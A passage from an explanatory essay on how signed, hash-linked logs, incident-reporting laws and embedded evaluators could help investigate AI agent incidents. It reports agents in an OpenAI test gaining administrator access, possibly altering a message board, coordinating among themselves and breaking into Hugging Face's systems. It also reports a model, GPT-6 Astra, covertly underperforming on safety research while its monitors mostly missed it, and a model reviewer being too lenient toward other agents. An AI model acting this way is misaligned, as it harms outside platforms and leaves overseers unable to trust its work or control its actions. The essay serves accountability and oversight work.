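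Signed records would have helped most inside OpenAI. The LessWrong essay proposes that a program outside the agent's control sign and timestamp every command and link the records by hashes. METR's researchers would then have had exact times and better evidence of which commands ran. The program would have to run on a separate machine, because these agents replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. A signer they could tamper with might have put valid signatures on false records.

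If OpenAI had sent an outside witness the number of test runs and a hash of the logs every hour, the researchers could also have learned how much they were missing. METR could have asked for all the logs and checked them against the witness's records, instead of trying to find out who wrote sample messages. But the agents also exchanged some messages and files through outside services, which the logs might not have covered.

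Another reason to keep a copy of the message board elsewhere is that agents may have been able to alter the original. OpenAI saved the board's contents on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to machines that ran its server. METR saw no successful deletions or changes, but it had no transcripts from July 19 and cannot rule them out. A hash on the same server would not prove that the messages were intact, since anyone who controls the server can replace the hash along with the messages. OpenAI would have needed to keep hashes where the agents could not write, along with a full copy to restore any missing messages.

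Investigators could not have determined from signatures why the agents attacked. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions to the tasks. Both organizations had access to the agents' written reasoning but still had to interpret it.

On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents set up their own system for signing important messages, such as instructions to wait or go ahead. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages out of about 63,000. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The LessWrong essay praises the agents for solving a problem that their operators had neglected. But the signatures could show only which agent had given an instruction, and some of those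 instructions probably helped coordinate the attack.

### Poor work in an accurate log

Accurate records are not enough if nobody can judge the quality of the work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

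OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior. Signatures would not have helped, because a log can record exactly what the model did without showing that it could have done better. A single failure would not have looked suspicious, since the model left about 84 percent of the items unfinished even in the better case. OpenAI measured the difference by giving the model comparable work under two descriptions. A customer of firm A could try the same test, but would first have to suspect a problem.

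Someone also has to decide what the model should have done. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks the model arguably should have openly refused many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. If another AI model makes these judgments, it may be too sympathetic, as Sol was when it reviewed the Hugging Face transcripts.

### Incident reports and evaluators inside companies

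After the Hugging Face incident, METR urged AI companies to log such cases systematically and open the most serious ones to independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some channels for outside scrutiny already exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

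Evaluators have also begun working inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Channel | What outsiders see | What the company can hold back | What signed records could add |
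|---|---|---|---|
| State incident reports | The developer's account of an incident | Incidents that it overlooks or wrongly considers too minor | Hashes showing whether the logs changed after the incident |
| METR's August investigation | The transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Any non-public information, and evidence outside the agreed scope | Exact times and a check that the set was complete |
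| METR's staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Narrow parts of a report, though it cannot veto publication | Other platforms' accounts of what Anthropic's agents did there |
| The four evaluators at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay | Other platforms' accounts, and a count of the logs outside the scope |

The reporting deadlines are useful only if the company recognizes that it has something to report. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, so a 15-day deadline from that day would have fallen on August 4. If OpenAI had treated the July 5 compromise of its own server as reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A regulator who read that report could have asked why the tests had resumed.

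The legal duty to report falls on the developer, but the affected platform may notice first and have better evidence of the damage. A regulator could use a signed record from Hugging Face to check OpenAI's report. Hugging Face could leave things out too, for instance to hide a weakness in its own security, so the regulator would need both accounts.

An evaluator inside OpenAI can read an agent's reasoning and question the staff, which is impossible with a signed record alone. In July, an evaluator might have spotted the Hugging Face credentials on the message board, but would have had to pick them out from the activity of tens of thousands of agents. Hugging Face could have sent a signed notice telling the evaluator what to search for.

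Firm A would be harder to investigate. New York's law covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that runs a shopping agent has no METR staff in its offices. B could report the 4,000 malformed requests to the company that supplies A's model, but that company earns money from A and may not have A's instructions or logs.
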